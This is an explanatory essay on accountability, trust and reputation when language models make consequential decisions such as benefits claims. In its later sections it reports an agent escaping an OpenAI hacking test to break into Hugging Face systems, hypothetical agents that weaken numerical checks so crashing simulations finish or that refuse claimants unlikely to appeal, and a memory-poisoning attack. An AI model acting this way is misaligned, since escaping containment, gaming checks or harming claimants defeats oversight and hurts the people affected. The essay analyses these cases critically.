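# Delegating consequential decisions to language models: accountability, trust and human reputation

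## What it means to delegate a decision and to answer for one

Public agencies, banks, hospitals and employers decide every day who gets a pension, a loan, an operation or a job. Such decisions are consequential, meaning that they substantially affect another person's money, health, liberty, work or rights. Usually they have been made by an identifiable person with a superior and a career at stake, and those affected could ask that person why. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now read the same files and write the same letters. How far an organisation should let them make these decisions depends partly on how well they perform and partly on accountability, meaning who has to explain the decision afterwards, to whom, and with what at stake.

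In an invented case, a benefits officer at a public agency must grant or refuse a disability claim from a former warehouse worker with a spinal injury. Her own doctor writes that she cannot sit or stand for more than half an hour. The agency's doctor, who saw her once, writes that she could do desk work. A grant gives her a monthly income, and a refusal sends her back to look for a job. The officer is the decider, the person who has the authority to settle the claim and in whose name the letter goes out. His agency has bought access to a language model, which makes the agency the model's deployer. The developer is the organization that built it.

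The officer can ask the model for advice, such as how the rules treat a condition that varies from day to day, or have it summarise the medical file, and then make up his own mind. He can also use it for clerical help by having it draft the letter once he has decided. If the draft arrives before he has decided and already contains a result and reasons, it is a recommendation, even if the software labels it a draft. He then weighs the proposed outcome along with everything else in the file.

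Under sign-off, the model produces a finished decision, which takes effect once the officer formally approves it. He may or may not read the file first. Under full delegation, no officer sees the claim, and the model's output itself triggers the letter and any payment.

Delegating a decision means letting another party settle it, rather than asking that party for advice. Whether a decision has been delegated depends more on what people do than on what the procedure says. An officer who approves every proposal within seconds has delegated the decisions, even though he signed them all. A model that settles a claim still does not become the decider, because it holds no authority and the letter goes out in the name of the officer or the agency.

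### What a language model is

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developer trains it on a very large body of writing, adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until it predicts well which token (a word or a piece of one) comes next. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on accountability for these systems, writes the prediction as $P(x_t \mid x_{1:t-1})$, the probability of each candidate token given all the tokens before it. Further training teaches the model to answer questions and follow instructions. After that, the weights stay fixed while the model is in use, so they don't change when it reads the warehouse worker's file or when she complains about the result.

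Everything specific to her claim enters through the prompt, the text that the model receives for one call. The prompt typically holds standing instructions from the deployer (the system prompt), the documents and the question. Software then draws a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Because the draws are random, the same file can produce a different answer on a second run, though deployers can choose settings that reduce the variation. Chaturvedi and colleagues give an example, with illustrative numbers, in which ten answers to one clinical question fall into three groups by meaning, of seven, two and one. A claimant who received the single outlying answer would want to know that the other nine were different.

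The model keeps nothing between calls. If it proposed a refusal on Monday, it has no record of that on Tuesday unless the deployer stored one and puts it into the new prompt. Deployers can also connect a model to tools, which makes it an agent. The model writes a request to look up a payment history or send a letter, other software carries out the request, and the outcome goes back into the prompt for the next step. Fully delegating the disability claim requires some arrangement like this, because a model on its own only produces text.

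It is therefore hard to identify one stable thing that made the decision. The weights are fixed during use, but Chaturvedi and colleagues note that developers replace them after release, along with safety layers and system prompts, and that deployers change the documents and instructions they supply. The system a regulator inspects may not be the one running a week later. The instructions alone can greatly affect what a model does. In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 invented dilemmas. In some, the model played an administrator who finds that favouritism has put an unqualified person ahead of a qualified one, and had to choose between keeping quiet and leaking the data. System prompts could override the models' usual safe behaviour. The models were small, so the result may not fully apply to the strongest ones. But it shows how an edit to a system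 prompt, perhaps by a contractor the officer has never met, could change the answer on a claim while the rules and the evidence stay the same.

### Accountability and the words around it

The public administration scholar Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and reach a judgement, and the actor may then face consequences.

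In the benefits case, the officer is the actor. The forum might be his manager, a journalist, an auditor or, if the claimant appeals, a tribunal with the power to call him. His obligation to appear can be formal, as before a tribunal, or informal, as before the press. He must give an account of what he did with the file and why he preferred one doctor's opinion to the other's. The tribunal can then question him, for example about whether he noticed that the agency's doctor had met the claimant only once. It then passes judgement by upholding or overturning the refusal. Finally, the officer may face consequences, such as a reprimand, a poor appraisal or a reputation for carelessness among his colleagues.

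Scholars disagree about that last step. Some would count reporting, debate and judgement alone as accountability. Bovens holds that without at least the possibility of a sanction, the actor is merely supplying information. But he accepts informal consequences, and his example is Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner whose public image and career collapsed amid publicity over allegations of nepotism. He also accepts sanctions imposed by someone else, as when an ombudsman exposes a failing and leaves it to parliament to act. A language model can give reasons and respond to questions about them, so it comes much closer to being accountable if the definition doesn't require a sanction.

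People also use "accountability" more loosely, as praise. *Two Concepts of Accountability* (Bovens, 2010) cites a survey that found the word in the titles of 50 to 70 bills in each two-year US Congress from 2001 to 2006, most of which hardly used it again. Bovens separates accountability as a virtue, a willingness to act fairly and openly, from accountability as a mechanism, the relationship just described. Developers can train a model towards the virtue, and Nguyen and colleagues describe value alignment, the effort to make models follow human norms, as an attempt to do this. Even if a well-trained model wrote fairer and clearer letters than the officer, the claimant would still need a forum that could call someone to account for them. Nguyen and colleagues hold that an AI system cannot be a real actor in the mechanism because it lacks legal personhood. They treat it as a "proxy actor" whose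 stated reasons auditors can study, and say this method implies nothing about moral agency.

Answerability is the part of accountability in which a person gives their reasons and responds to questions about them. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* applies the term to the first step, in which the actor gives reasons, while Bovens links it to the questioning that follows.

Responsibility is wider than accountability. An officer who misreads a claim file that nobody ever reopens is responsible for the mistake but never gives an account of it. Responsibility can mean a duty that comes with a role, or it can mean that someone may fairly be praised or blamed. On the usual philosophical view, which Trystan Goetze sets out in *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* on the Blog of the APA, people are responsible for an outcome only if they controlled the actions that caused it and were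 in a position to know what they were doing. If a model settles the claim, possibly no one meets both conditions, and philosophers call the result a responsibility gap.

Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty for harm. An agency can compensate the claimant without anyone explaining anything to her, which is why Chaturvedi and colleagues call liability without accountability "punishment without proof".

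Reputation is what others believe about an actor based on its past conduct, and it affects the actor's future opportunities. Reliance is counting on something to work, as the officer counts on the agency's database. Trust adds the expectation that the other party will respond to one's dependence on it, and people disagree about whether a machine can meet that expectation.

### The slide attributed to IBM

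A widely shared photograph shows a sheet of paper that reads, "A computer can never be held accountable. Therefore a computer must never make a ..."

The sheet supposedly comes from an internal IBM training course in 1979. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, traces the image to a February 2017 tweet. The person who posted it gave that origin and later wrote that a flood in 2019 had destroyed the original. Jonty Wareing looked for the source, but IBM's corporate archives told him that several searches had found nothing. He also learned that branch offices often produced material that nobody archived. Bonderud, in *AI decision-making* on IBM's own website, nevertheless credits the line to an "IBM Training Manual, 1979". Bonderud also asks whether AI should make management decisions and answers "Maybe". The sheet may well be genuine, but nobody can now produce it,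 so its reasoning has to be judged without relying on IBM's authority.

As printed, the reasoning is incomplete. Filled in, it runs:

1. No one can hold a computer accountable.
2. Only something that others can hold accountable may make a management decision.
3. So a computer must not make management decisions.

The argument depends mostly on the second line, which does not appear on the slide. "Management" is also narrower than necessary, since the same argument would cover the disability claim and any other consequential decision.

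Goetze offers a defence using the example of a loan application. A rejected applicant can ask a human adviser for reasons, challenge them, and appeal to a supervisor or a regulator. With a computer that accepts only the fields on its form, the applicant can do none of this and has no way to raise circumstances the form leaves out. Language models weaken part of that contrast, because they accept whatever the applicant types and will produce reasons on request. Goetze's other point does not depend on the state of the technology. Even a system that is nearly always right will sometimes be wrong, and the person it wrongs still needs someone to answer for the error.

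In *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, Masley disputes the first premise, arguing that people hold computers to far higher standards than they hold one another and can monitor and alter them far more freely. Computers do escape social punishment, but on Masley's account that is only a means to an end. This is a serious reply if the end is fewer wrong refusals, because an agency can correct a model across all its claims at once and cannot do that with its staff. But it changes what "accountable" means. Correcting the model helps the next claimant, whereas the warehouse worker wanted somebody to justify the refusal to her and to face some consequence if they could not.

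A simpler objection to the second premise is that the actor can be an organisation, as Bovens allows, and the agency is still there when its model refuses a claim. The claimant can appeal against the agency, a court can question it and a newspaper can embarrass it. If these give her everything she could have had from the officer, the slide's conclusion does not follow, because she needs someone to be accountable for the decision, but not necessarily whatever weighed the evidence. A defender of the slide would have to add that accountability loses something when it passes from whoever weighed the evidence to someone who did not.

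That addition is plausible but far from obvious. When the officer decides, the consequences of a bad decision can reach him, and he knows this while reading the file. When a model decides, the consequences fall on the officer who signed, the agency and the claimant, but not on the model. This mismatch is an accountability asymmetry. How much it matters depends on how the prospect of consequences affected the quality of the officer's decisions, and on whether anything else can have the same effect.

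### The dispute of November 2026

In late 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies were arguing in public about a much larger version of the same choice. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published on 25 November, that some employees of Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had come to think that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. Mills also cited past remarks by Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, who had said in February of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Amodei had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to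 undermine human oversight.

According to Mills, supporters of the handover view argue that once an AI system demonstrably prevents more deaths than people do, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational or even unethical. They point to self-driving cars. Rivals objected on other grounds. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said that he wanted people to have agency over the future.

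Some of those who expect a handover do not welcome it. In a Harvard lecture he published as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), OpenAI executive Dean Ball described a "silent consensus" in the industry. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that people in the industry share a sense that the outcome is inevitable but do not agree that it is good. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an employee of a large AI company who called rule by AI "not my preferred outcome" but saw no alternative.

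Amodei replied the same day. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reported for Newsweek that he called it absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender free will to AI, and that he said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He objected that the report blurred AI governing society, which he opposes, with AI completing a particular task from beginning to end. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, his view of AI completing whole tasks is mixed, and he considers more autonomy clearly desirable in many cases, such as driving, drug design and software. He also complained that rivals repeat slogans about human control while building the same products. Axios stood by its story. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*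 (2026) noted that his post did not address his earlier remarks. On 5 December, Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, still argued that it was reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supported a handover.

The performance argument depends on how good the decisions are, while the slide's objection would apply even to a computer that decided better than any manager, so neither answers the other. Self-driving cars are also a favorable example for the performance argument, because crashes are easy to count. By contrast, two careful officers can disagree about the warehouse worker's claim, and no later event will show which of them was right.

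Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is harder to apply to her case than to his examples, none of which involves ruling on what another person may have. The agency can treat her claim as a task, one file among thousands that has a clear beginning and ends with a form letter, but to her it is the state's decision on whether she has an income.

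## How a person's reputation makes a decision more careful

A benefits officer has two conflicting medical reports on a claimant. He could read both in full and ring the claimant's doctor, or he could skim them and side with the agency's own doctor. The refusal letter might look the same either way. Concern for his reputation may keep him from skimming, because a careless refusal can be overturned on appeal, and his manager and colleagues would then think less of him. Economists have worked out in some detail when this concern is strong enough to change what people do. Psychologists have tested when it improves people's judgement and found that it does so less often than one might expect.

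### Informing and punishing

Reputation helps people predict how someone will behave, and it punishes bad behaviour by closing off future opportunities. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) illustrates both functions with online platforms. On eBay, accumulated feedback lets buyers deal with sellers they have never met, and sellers with strong histories can charge more. On Uber, a low rating discourages passengers from riding with a driver, and the company may permanently remove drivers whose ratings fall below its threshold. Punishment can also deter others, as when scientists see what happens to a colleague whose fraud is exposed.

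A good record can show that something is reliable without making it more careful. A doctor relies on a thermometer because it has a good record, and testing is enough to establish how reliable it is. A person's record also gives them a motive to be careful, since an officer who expects others to keep track of their decisions has a reason to read the second report. Hu and colleagues argue that this motive depends on preconditions, such as a lasting identity and sensitivity to sanctions, that language models do not meet.

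Reputations can also be a poor guide to quality. Nearly all Airbnb listings have between 4.5 and 5 stars, and Hu and colleagues note that much of the growth in ratings reflects laxer standards rather than better service. Similarly, if a manager rates every officer as excellent, the ratings don't show which officers are better, and they don't deter anyone from making careless decisions.

### Good standing has to be worth something

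A bad reputation can only hurt people who have something to lose. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, showed this for firms selling goods whose quality buyers can't judge before they pay. In their model, no court enforces the seller's promise, and managers care only about money. But buyers tell one another everything at no cost, so a firm that cheats one customer loses all future sales of the good.

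Even with such well-informed buyers, firms cheat under ordinary perfect competition. Competition has pushed the price down to cost, so a firm loses nothing by giving up future sales. It stays honest only if its future profits, discounted because they arrive later, exceed the one-time gain from cheating. For that, the price must be far enough above the costs the firm could recover by leaving the business. Klein and Leffler point out that Adam Smith noticed something similar about people in 1776. Goldsmiths earned more than workers of equal ingenuity because customers had to trust them with precious metals, and Smith thought the same was true of physicians and lawyers. For the benefits officer, the premium is what his good standing adds each year, such as better pay, interesting postings or a secure job.

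Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, treats a reputation as a capital asset. A new firm builds it by selling good products at the price of poor ones until buyers learn better. After that, the firm can either maintain the asset or "milk" it, by cutting quality and charging the old price until buyers catch on. Shapiro derives the price at which maintaining it pays:

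$$p(q) = c(q) + r\,[c(q) - c(q_0)]$$

Here $c(q)$ is the cost of making a product of quality $q$, $c(q_0)$ is the cost of making the lowest quality on sale, and $r$ is the interest rate per period. If a good product costs 100 to make, a poor one costs 60 and the interest rate is 10%, the premium has to be 4. Shapiro (1983) explains in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* that the premium also repays sellers for what they invested in becoming known.

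The formula assumes that buyers always discover the true quality one period later. If they do so only with probability $d$, then $r/d$ replaces $r$. At $d$ = 20% the premium rises from 4 to 20, because a reputation that bad work rarely damages must be worth much more to prevent it. Long delays in discovery have a similar effect. Shapiro (1982), in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, concluded that reputations work only imperfectly because they reward quality after a lag.

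Benefit decisions suffer from both problems. An appeal takes time, some claimants never appeal, and an error in a close case may never come to light. There is no reason to expect a public agency to make up for this by paying five times as much for a careful reputation.

### When a check is worth making

The same reasoning gives a simple condition for an individual decision-maker. This illustration is loosely based on these models, uses invented numbers and leaves out a lot.

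Suppose the officer is wondering whether to ring the claimant's doctor, which would cost him $c$ in time and trouble. If he skips the call, the chance of a wrong decision rises by $\Delta e$. A wrong decision hurts him only if someone finds the error and traces it to him, which has probability $d$. Even then he may bear only a share $s$ of the blame. Finally, let $L$ be what he would lose if his standing were gone and all the blame were his. The expected cost of skipping the call is the product of these four quantities, so making it is worth his while if

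$$c \leq \Delta e \cdot d \cdot s \cdot L$$

To find $L$, let $\pi$ be the yearly premium from good standing and $\delta$ the discount factor, meaning the value today of one unit of money a year from now. The officer would lose the premium next year and every year after that:

$$L = \delta\pi + \delta^2\pi + \delta^3\pi + \dots = \frac{\delta\pi}{1-\delta}$$

With a premium of 10,000 a year and a discount factor of 0.9, $L$ is 9,000 / 0.1 = 90,000. Suppose carelessness adds one percentage point to the chance of error, the chance of discovery is 20%, and the officer carries all of the blame. Skipping the call then costs him 0.01 × 0.2 × 1 × 90,000 = 180 on average, so he makes the call if it costs 60.

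Suppose now that a language model recommended the refusal, and that the officer could shift three quarters of the blame to the model if the decision turned out wrong. His share falls to 0.25 and his expected loss to 45. That is less than 60, so he no longer rings the doctor, although the call is no harder to make and would prevent the same errors as before. With these numbers, he stops calling once his share of the blame falls below one third. Experiments would be needed to find out how readily people excuse a decision-maker in this way.

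Because the factors multiply, cutting $s$, the officer's share of the blame, to a quarter has the same effect as cutting the chance of discovery from 20% to 5%. An agency could therefore compensate for shared blame by auditing more. With $s$ at 0.25, the officer goes back to making the call once the chance of discovery reaches about 27%.

The condition leaves out the harm to the claimant. If a wrong refusal costs her 20,000, the call saves her 200 on average, more than three times what it costs the officer, so it is worth making no matter who takes the blame. But reputation can also produce too much care. An officer who bears all the blame would pay up to 180 to avoid a one-percentage-point rise in the risk of an error, even if the error would cost the claimant only 2,000 and avoiding that rise would save her just 20 on average.

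The condition also rests on the harsh assumption that one traced error ends the officer's good standing, and on the assumption that he has no conscience. Klein and Leffler likewise assumed that managers place no value on honesty for its own sake. Many officers would call the doctor because a woman's income depends on it. Reputation matters most for those who wouldn't, and for conscientious officers when they are tired or in a hurry to finish.

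### Reputation over a career

The premium ends when the officer retires. With $k$ years left, $L$ in the example is 90,000 × (1 − 0.9^k^). Four years before retirement, skipping the call still costs the officer about 62 on average, so he makes it. He stops making the call with three years left, when the figure falls to about 49.

Game theorists once worried that a known end date could remove the officer's reason to be careful from his first day. On his last case he has no reputation left to protect, so everyone expects him to be careless. Being careful on the case before would not change that expectation, so he gains nothing by it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier case. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) examines this puzzle in the case of a chain store that faces a series of possible competitors. Fighting a competitor costs the store more than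 giving in, so it only makes sense if it scares off later competitors, and by the same backward reasoning it never scares them off.

Kreps and Wilson changed one assumption by letting the competitors think there is a small chance that this store enjoys fighting. An ordinary store then has a reason to fight too, because giving in once would reveal that it doesn't enjoy fighting. They observed that a reputation seems to be more powerful the more fragile it is. In one of their examples, the chance is 10%, and a competitor gains as much if the store gives in as it loses if the store fights. No competitor enters until only three are left, however long the series is.

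This suggests that even if the officer is not careful by nature, he may behave carefully because his colleagues think he could be, and one exposed blunder would change their minds. Kreps and Wilson were cautious about generalizing such results, since small changes in what the players are uncertain about can greatly change how they play. The evidence about a person's carefulness is also less clear in an office than in their game, because a good officer will sometimes lose an appeal and a careless one may be lucky.

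*Managerial Incentive Problems* (Holmström, 1999) models a manager whose output each year is the sum of talent, effort and luck. Employers see only the total and set next year's wage by the talent they infer from it, so the manager works harder to look more talented. Holmström compares his situation to a rat race, because employers expect the extra effort and allow for it, but would mistake lower output for a lack of talent if he eased off.

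How much effort this produces depends on how quickly employers change their minds. Suppose talent drifts over time, so that there is always something new to learn, and let $\mu$ be the weight that employers keep on their old opinion when a new result comes in. One extra unit of output today raises next year's wage by $1-\mu$, the following year's by $\mu(1-\mu)$, and so on. In today's money, that adds up to

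$$\frac{\delta(1-\mu)}{1-\delta\mu}$$

The manager would put in the efficient amount of effort if this return were 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, it is about 0.82 when $\mu$ is 0.5, and about 0.47 when results are so noisy that employers put a weight of 0.9 on their old opinion. *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrects some mathematical errors in this part of Holmström's paper and finds that the results stay qualitatively the same.

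If talent is fixed instead, the incentive gradually disappears as employers learn what that talent is. Holmström therefore expects people to work hardest early in their careers, when others know least about them. He cites a study in which younger workers tended to be more productive than older ones in the same kind of job, but he says its evidence was not overwhelmingly strong. At the benefits agency, reputation should do the most to encourage care in a new officer whose results the agency can judge well, and the least in a veteran deciding cases where nobody can tell a good decision from a bad one.

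### Staking a reputation on a statement

The officer's reputation depends partly on particular statements he makes. If he writes that the medical evidence shows the claimant can do desk work, and a tribunal learns that he never opened her doctor's letter, people will believe him less next time. Staking your reputation on a statement means letting others think less of you if it turns out false and more of you if it turns out true.

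Benson-Tilsen argues in *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025) that people need speakers to stake their reputations on what they say, because listeners can verify so little of what they hear. People keep track of who has been right about what, perhaps trusting one friend on mathematics and another on handling emotions, and they rely on those records when they have no time to check. The records stop being useful if a speaker can withdraw that stake afterwards by explaining that the text was only chatbot output.

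Listeners also have to be able to question the speaker and find out where a claim came from. In one of Benson-Tilsen's examples, David decides that Alice should be ostracised because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. If Carol and Bob are both relying on Eve, David has only one witness, but he can discover this only if someone traces each accusation to its source. According to Benson-Tilsen, model text gives unsourced summaries of what people generally say, and there is nobody to question about them. The argument does not depend on whether models have minds, because even if they do, their text is not the testimony of the person who passes it on.

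Willison, who traced the IBM slide, sets a different limit. He is happy to use language models for many purposes but won't share their unreviewed output, which he calls "slop", because he publishes under his own name and stakes his credibility on it. By that standard, the officer may let a model draft his letter if he checks it and takes responsibility for it.

Benson-Tilsen doubts that this kind of checking is thorough enough, arguing that people who haven't investigated a surprising claim in model text don't know enough to pass it on, and that people who have could write something better themselves. The second point seems weak for a benefits letter, because the claimant doesn't need original prose and a draft that the officer has really checked can be as accurate as one he typed himself. The first point is harder to answer, since it applies to every sentence the officer let through without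 checking.

Benson-Tilsen considers and rejects a more basic reply, which is that readers only see the text, so if an officer and a model would write identical letters, it should make no difference which of them wrote it. The reply is right about anything a reader can check. If a letter refuses a claim because the claimant scored 12 points and the rules require 15, she can look up the rule and compare the numbers, whoever wrote the letter. The same is true of a mathematical proof.

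The reply fails for claims the reader cannot check. "She bent forward without pain" is evidence only if someone watched her do it, and its weight depends on that person's honesty and competence. "Nothing else in the file supports the claim" is also hard to confirm from the letter alone. An argument can be valid at every step and still omit her doctor's report, so a reader who follows the reasoning can still be misled by the choice of facts.

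A measured error rate could partly replace a signature here. If tests on thousands of files showed that a model's summaries almost never left out relevant evidence, the claimant would have some reason to trust the summary of her file, much as the doctor trusts the thermometer. But there would still be nobody who stood to lose anything by being wrong about her.

### When reputation makes decisions worse

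People who fear for their reputation want to look right, and a bad decision is sometimes the safest way to do that. Keynes wrote in 1936 that it is better for reputation "to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally".

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed how concern for reputation can lead managers to copy one another's investments and ignore their own information. In their model, two managers decide in turn whether to invest. Each is either smart or dumb and does not know which. Smart managers receive useful information about the investment, and dumb ones receive noise. Employers later see both decisions and the outcome, and judge whether each manager is smart.

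Suppose the first manager invests and the second has received bad news. Scharfstein and Stein assumed that smart managers tend to receive the same information, so a disagreement makes both managers look more likely to be dumb. If the second manager copies the first and the investment fails, the market can attribute the failure to bad luck that would have misled smart managers too. He therefore ignores his bad news and invests.

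In *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) found that herding does not generally need this assumption. Suppose everyone initially gives the investment a 55% chance of success. The first manager's good news and the second's bad news cancel out, which leaves the chance at 55%. Success is still more likely than failure, so the second manager can expect to look smarter if he invests. If success earns 1 and failure loses 2, investing loses 0.35 on average, but the owners bear that loss. An officer who hears an appeal after a colleague's refusal is in a similar position, and perhaps so is one who sees a model's recommendation before opening the file.

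An established reputation may partly protect a person who makes a mistake. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* reports a comparison of stock analysts who had won awards with runners-up of similar ability. According to the paper, a high reputation makes herding less likely, because it strengthens analysts' confidence in their own information and softens the consequences if things go badly. This fits awkwardly with the care condition, in which having more to lose always makes people more careful. The two are compatible if a strong reputation can survive one mistake, a possibility that the simple form of the condition rules out.

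Herding is one kind of defensive choice, a decision that protects the decider at someone else's expense. Barber, Heath and Odean's *Reason-based Choice Among Group and Individual Investors in the Stock Market* gives the example of information systems managers, who often bought expensive IBM computers when cheaper ones were probably just as good. The saying was that no one ever got fired for buying IBM. Holmström gives a related explanation for managers who avoid risk. A risky project tests a manager's talent, and a manager who dislikes uncertainty about his future wage would rather avoid the test. He can always tell the firm that he found nothing worth investing in. If he must choose a project, he prefers one whose failure he could blame on outside causes.

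Benefits officers make defensive choices when one kind of mistake is easier to discover than the other. An officer protects himself by granting doubtful claims if refused claimants appeal and nobody reviews grants, and by refusing them if few claimants appeal and newspapers look for fraud. If his reputation mattered more to him, either habit would grow stronger, and the warehouse worker's medical evidence would have little effect on his decision.

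Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed psychological research on how people's judgement changes when they expect to have to justify it. They found that accountability can reduce bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse. It helps most when people know, before they make up their minds, that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they do not know. It also helps if that audience cares about accuracy and asks how they reached their judgement, rather than only whether things turned out well.

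People who have to justify a decision think about it more carefully when they don't know their audience's views. They have to anticipate objections from several directions, so they look harder at evidence against their own view. If they know what the audience thinks, they can simply adopt its position. In an experiment with a legal decision, Tetlock found that accountability improved people's memory of the evidence and stopped them from giving extra weight to whatever they had read first. It also matters when people learn that they will have to justify the decision, because someone who has already committed to an answer tends to spend the effort on defending it.

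Decision-makers outside the laboratory often know what their audience wants. Tetlock told Beck (2017) that political leaders routinely spend a lot of time with pollsters. In *Do the Right Thing*, Brown (1999) studied advertising agency professionals in a simulated meeting about advertising copy. Accountability did not always lead them to emphasise the most accurate information, and it could push them towards information that was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to. Hall and colleagues (2015) review other harmful effects of accountability, including more age stereotyping, wasted resources and flawed performance evaluations.

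Tetlock told Beck that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement, and that only "quite specialized, carefully crafted forms of accountability" make people more self-critical and more resistant to bias. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) shows how many forms accountability can take even in a single profession, intelligence analysis. Analysts may answer to peers or superiors, to friendly or hostile questioners, and to people who tolerate dissent or punish it. A result found for one combination may not hold for another.

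The kind of task also matters, because asking people to justify their process may help only when they have to weigh and combine all the available information (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2017). Deciding the disability claim requires this, so the right sort of scrutiny could help the officer. He has good reason to read both doctors' reports if he expects a tribunal he has never met to ask how he chose between them, but if he expects only a monthly review by a manager who wants fewer claims granted, he has a reason to look for grounds to refuse.

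## Why sanctions do not reach a language model, and attempts to change that

An officer who overlooks a doctor's letter when deciding a disability claim could lose a promotion if the claimant wins her appeal. If a language model makes the same mistake, the agency may rewrite the prompt and the developer may retrain the model, but the model has no career to damage. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, argues that this accountability asymmetry remains even when the model is well trained and the firm behind it is liable for harm.

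DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, writes mainly about agents that run scientific simulations. An agent told to finish a simulation that keeps crashing could loosen the numerical tolerance or drop the diagnostic that flags the fault. The run would then finish, but with a result that nobody should believe. A scientist could take the same shortcut, but would know that colleagues might find out.

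### Sanctions and updates

After a mistake, reprimanding the officer or retraining the model may make the next one less likely. On DeBardeleben's account, a sanction works by changing the future of the person who acted, whereas an update changes an artefact or the way people use it. Only the sanction can affect the decision beforehand, because the officer knows it might come.

Training resembles sanctioning, because developers reward and penalise a model's outputs, but it ends before the model reads any claims. The model then faces no penalty for a wrong refusal. The officer may be careful because he could be reprimanded, even if he never has been and perhaps never will be. The argument doesn't depend on whether models are conscious, and DeBardeleben takes no position on that.

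A model may still be good at predicting consequences. If the officer asked how a tribunal would treat the refusal, it might correctly answer that the claimant would probably win. DeBardeleben points out that predicting a result is different from having a stake in it. Predictions affect what an agent does only through the goals it has from its training and instructions, and with the wrong goal they can do harm. Suppose the agency tells an agent to clear the backlog with as few successful appeals as possible. The better the agent predicts who will appeal, the more easily it can meet the target by refusing people who won't.

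DeBardeleben also discusses a July 2026 incident in which an agent escaped its environment during an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability. It got out through an unknown software flaw and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for solutions to the test. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days. Nobody directed each step, but OpenAI had instructed the system to attempt advanced attacks, reduced its refusals and relied on containment that failed. DeBardeleben objects to saying the model "went rogue", because it was still pursuing the task OpenAI set. Blaming the model draws attention away from the people who decided what it could reach.

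### What a working reputation requires

Hu and colleagues list eight conditions that a reputation system must meet to keep anyone honest. The table shows how each applies to the officer and to a model that settles claims at the same agency.

| Condition | The officer | The model |
|---|---|---|
| The same party persists over time | He is one person, whatever his job title | The product name can stay the same while the developer or agency replaces what is behind it |
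| Past behaviour predicts future behaviour | His habits change slowly | Its behaviour can change overnight with a new version or prompt |
| The same parties deal with each other repeatedly | He faces the same manager and tribunal for years | The agency uses it every day, but not always in the same version |
| Both sides remember | He and his manager both remember a reprimand | The agency can keep records, but the model has only what someone puts in the prompt |
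| Others can observe the behaviour | They see his letters, but rarely how he read the file | Software can log every document, prompt and answer |
| Losing standing hurts | He can lose pay, interesting work and respect | It has no pay or career, and no known equivalent of shame |
| A new identity is expensive | He cannot return next week as somebody else | A fresh copy under a new name costs almost nothing |
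| Others learn from the punishment | His colleagues hear about it | Other copies stay the same unless people change them |

Hu and colleagues trace the model's failures to four features of agents built on language models. One is that people can replace an agent's parts, from its weights to its stored memory, while its name and ratings stay the same. Some researchers have proposed giving agents permanent identifiers, like the tail numbers of aircraft. Hu and colleagues object that an aircraft stays physically the same between inspections and must be recertified after any modification, whereas an operator can change an agent without anyone noticing.

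Agents also lack a stable character. In one experiment, telling a model to adopt a persona made its output up to six times as toxic. A model's character can drift during a long conversation even when no one intends it.

Memory is a further weakness because it sits outside the model, where other people can edit it. Hu and colleagues imagine a "virtual jail", in which the operator writes into the prompt that the agent has served a punishment. The agent may apologize convincingly and promise to do better, but the lesson disappears when the operator clears the prompt. If the lesson is stored permanently, an attacker may be able to change it. One attack used only ordinary queries to plant false memories in agents, with a success rate of 98.2%.

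Finally, operators can copy agents freely. If an agent gets a bad reputation, its operator can delete it and start an identical one, so the punishment neither removes the offender nor warns anyone else.

Hu and colleagues are mostly concerned with strangers' agents on the open internet, where their argument is strongest. A benefits agency, by contrast, knows who supplied its model. It can require by contract that the version not change without notice, control the prompt and keep its own logs. These measures largely meet the conditions of identity, predictability and repeated dealings. The model may even be easier to observe than the officer, because nobody can log which pages he skimmed. But the agency still can't make a loss of standing hurt the model, or get one copy to learn from what happened to another without changing the model.

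### What a track record is still good for

An agency can meet only the conditions that make a record informative. Suppose reviewers check 300 of the model's decisions and find no mistakes. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.99^300^, or about 5%, so the rate is probably below 1%. A manager would rarely have 300 carefully checked decisions from a single officer.

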